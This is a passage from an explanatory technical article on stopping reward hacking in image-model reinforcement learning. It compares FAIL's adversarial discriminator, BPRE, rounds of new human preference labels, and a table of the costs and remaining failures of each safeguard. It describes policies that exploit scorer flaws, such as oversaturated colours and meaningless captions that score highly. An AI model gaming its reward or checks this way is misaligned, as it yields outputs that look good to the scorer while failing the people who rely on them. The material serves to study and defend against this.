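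BPRE makes this less likely by updating prototypes only from images with confident predictions, storing three examples per class, and phasing in the reward over the first 1,000 steps. In the published tests with ViT-B/16, it averaged 65.08% accuracy on the four shifted ImageNet sets, compared with 60.81% for TPT.

The changing reward contributed little to this. In a test on ImageNet with ResNet-50, adding the reward raised accuracy from 63.48% to 63.77%. BPRE therefore shows that a label-free loop can remain stable on these benchmarks, but gives only weak evidence that changing the reward helps.

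### A scorer trained against the policy

FAIL, the method that Ma and colleagues propose, replaces the fixed score with a discriminator, a model that learns to tell the policy's pictures from examples of good ones. The examples are the same 13,000 pictures, one per prompt, made by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. If $p(x)$ is the discriminator's probability that picture $x$ is one of the examples, its training maximises

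$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{examples}}[\log p(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[\log(1 - p(x))]$$

Training alternates between the two models. The discriminator takes a step on this objective, then the policy takes a step that makes its own pictures look more like examples.

Suppose the policy learns to use very strong colours because they raise $p$ to 0.9. The discriminator's next update trains it on those pictures, labelled as the policy's, and $p$ falls. The policy can benefit from the trick only until the discriminator learns to detect it.

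The policy update has two versions. FAIL-PD backpropagates the discriminator's gradient through the picture, as DRaFT does with a fixed scorer. FAIL-PG computes GRPO advantages from the reward $-\log(1 - p)$, which is 2.30 for a picture with $p = 0.9$ and 0.69 for one with $p = 0.5$.

The frozen reward model from the early-stopping test can be compared with FAIL-PD because it learned from the same example pictures. After 400 steps, FLUX scored 58.0 on UniGenBench with the frozen model and 62.2 with FAIL-PD. This is some of the most direct evidence that updating a scorer helps, but the comparison is imperfect because FAIL also uses the example pictures directly when it updates the policy.

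Ma and colleagues also combined FAIL-PD with a frozen HPSv3. DPG-Bench is a second test of how well pictures follow their prompts.

| Training | UniGenBench | DPG-Bench | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the examples | 58.22 | 80.34 | 9.28 |
| Frozen HPSv3 | 58.50 | 82.15 | 12.21 |
| FAIL-PD | 62.17 | 84.14 | 10.82 |
| FAIL-PD and frozen HPSv3 | 60.88 | 84.49 | 12.94 |

The run with HPSv3 alone greatly raised its HPSv3 score. It did worse than FAIL-PD on the other tests but no worse than imitation, which is a milder problem than the reward hacking they describe. Adding the discriminator improved all three results. With FAIL-PG, the combination recovered most of the loss on UniGenBench but lost much of the gain in HPSv3, so the two signals can also conflict.

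Training the discriminator alongside the policy adds a risk of instability, because each model learns while the other changes. FAIL-PG improved quickly but collapsed after about 450 steps, while FAIL-PD was still improving at step 2,000. Ma and colleagues first train the policy by imitation, then train the discriminator alone for 25 steps so that its early signals are useful. They say the method remains sensitive to its settings.

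The examples also limit what a model can learn from FAIL. The discriminator rewards pictures for resembling the examples, including any faults they share, and may penalise a good picture for having a different style.

### Retraining on new human labels

People can also correct the scorer directly by judging the policy's latest outputs. In each round, the policy produces pairs of outputs, people choose the better of each pair, and the scorer trains on their choices before the policy resumes training. The scorer's training makes those choices more probable under the standard formula for learning from preferences.

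Suppose the scorer gives a meaningless caption 1.0 and a good one 0.8. It predicts that people will choose the good caption with probability 0.45. When they choose it, the update raises the good caption's score and lowers the meaningless one's, both in proportion to 0.55, the probability the scorer gave to the wrong choice. The caption the policy used to exploit the scorer becomes a training example, as in FuRL, but this method also works for tasks without a clear definition of success.

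The obvious drawback is the time spent labelling. At 500 comparisons every 100 steps, a 2,000-step run needs 10,000 comparisons, which take about 28 hours at ten seconds each, and developers usually need more than one run. *RL-VLM-F* avoids this by having a VLM make the comparisons, but its reward model learns the VLM's errors.

The scorer is still frozen between rounds, so the policy can exploit it during that time. Shorter rounds reduce this risk but require people to label more often. Training the scorer only on the latest outputs may make it less accurate on earlier ones, so developers need to keep old comparisons in the training data. If people consistently prefer oversaturated pictures, new labels will train the scorer to reward them more.

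A changing scorer also makes training harder to manage. A score of 0.8 may not mean the same thing in different rounds, so a rising average no longer shows progress even on the proxy. With SAC, developers must also recompute the stored rewards whenever the scorer changes.

### What each approach costs and leaves unsolved

| Approach | Labels or other outside information | Extra computing | Main failures that remain |
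|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | a good starting policy | longer training | flaws that the scorer prefers |
| GRPO-Guard | none | very little | flaws that the scorer prefers |
| Early stopping | a trusted measure, such as 400 human comparisons per check | only the checks | improvements that training never reaches |
| Few steps and a reset | none | new training for every input | scorer errors on close decisions |
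| Several scorers | scorers with different errors | every scorer runs on every output | errors the scorers share |
| ArtifactReward | about 200 labelled images | a 7-billion-parameter VLM runs on every picture | other faults, and artifacts it misses |
| FuRL | a reliable success signal | two small networks and a second policy | tasks the policy never completes |
| BPRE | none | about 17 times plain CLIP's running time | mistakes that reinforce themselves |
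| FAIL | 13,000 example pictures | a second large model in training | instability and faults in the examples |
| New human labels | thousands of comparisons | repeated retraining of the scorer | raters' biases and exploits between rounds |

Only early stopping uses a trusted measure to control training, but users of the other approaches still need one to check whether their approach worked. Without that measure, they cannot tell whether the policy has improved or has found a new error in the scorer.

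Several of these safeguards address different problems and can work together without changing the main scorer. A KL penalty can preserve qualities the score doesn't measure, an added reward can target a known fault, and human comparisons can show when to stop training. Updating the scorer becomes worthwhile when training keeps exposing faults in it that nobody anticipated. Even then, the update helps only if it adds new information, such as real successes, good examples or human judgments.
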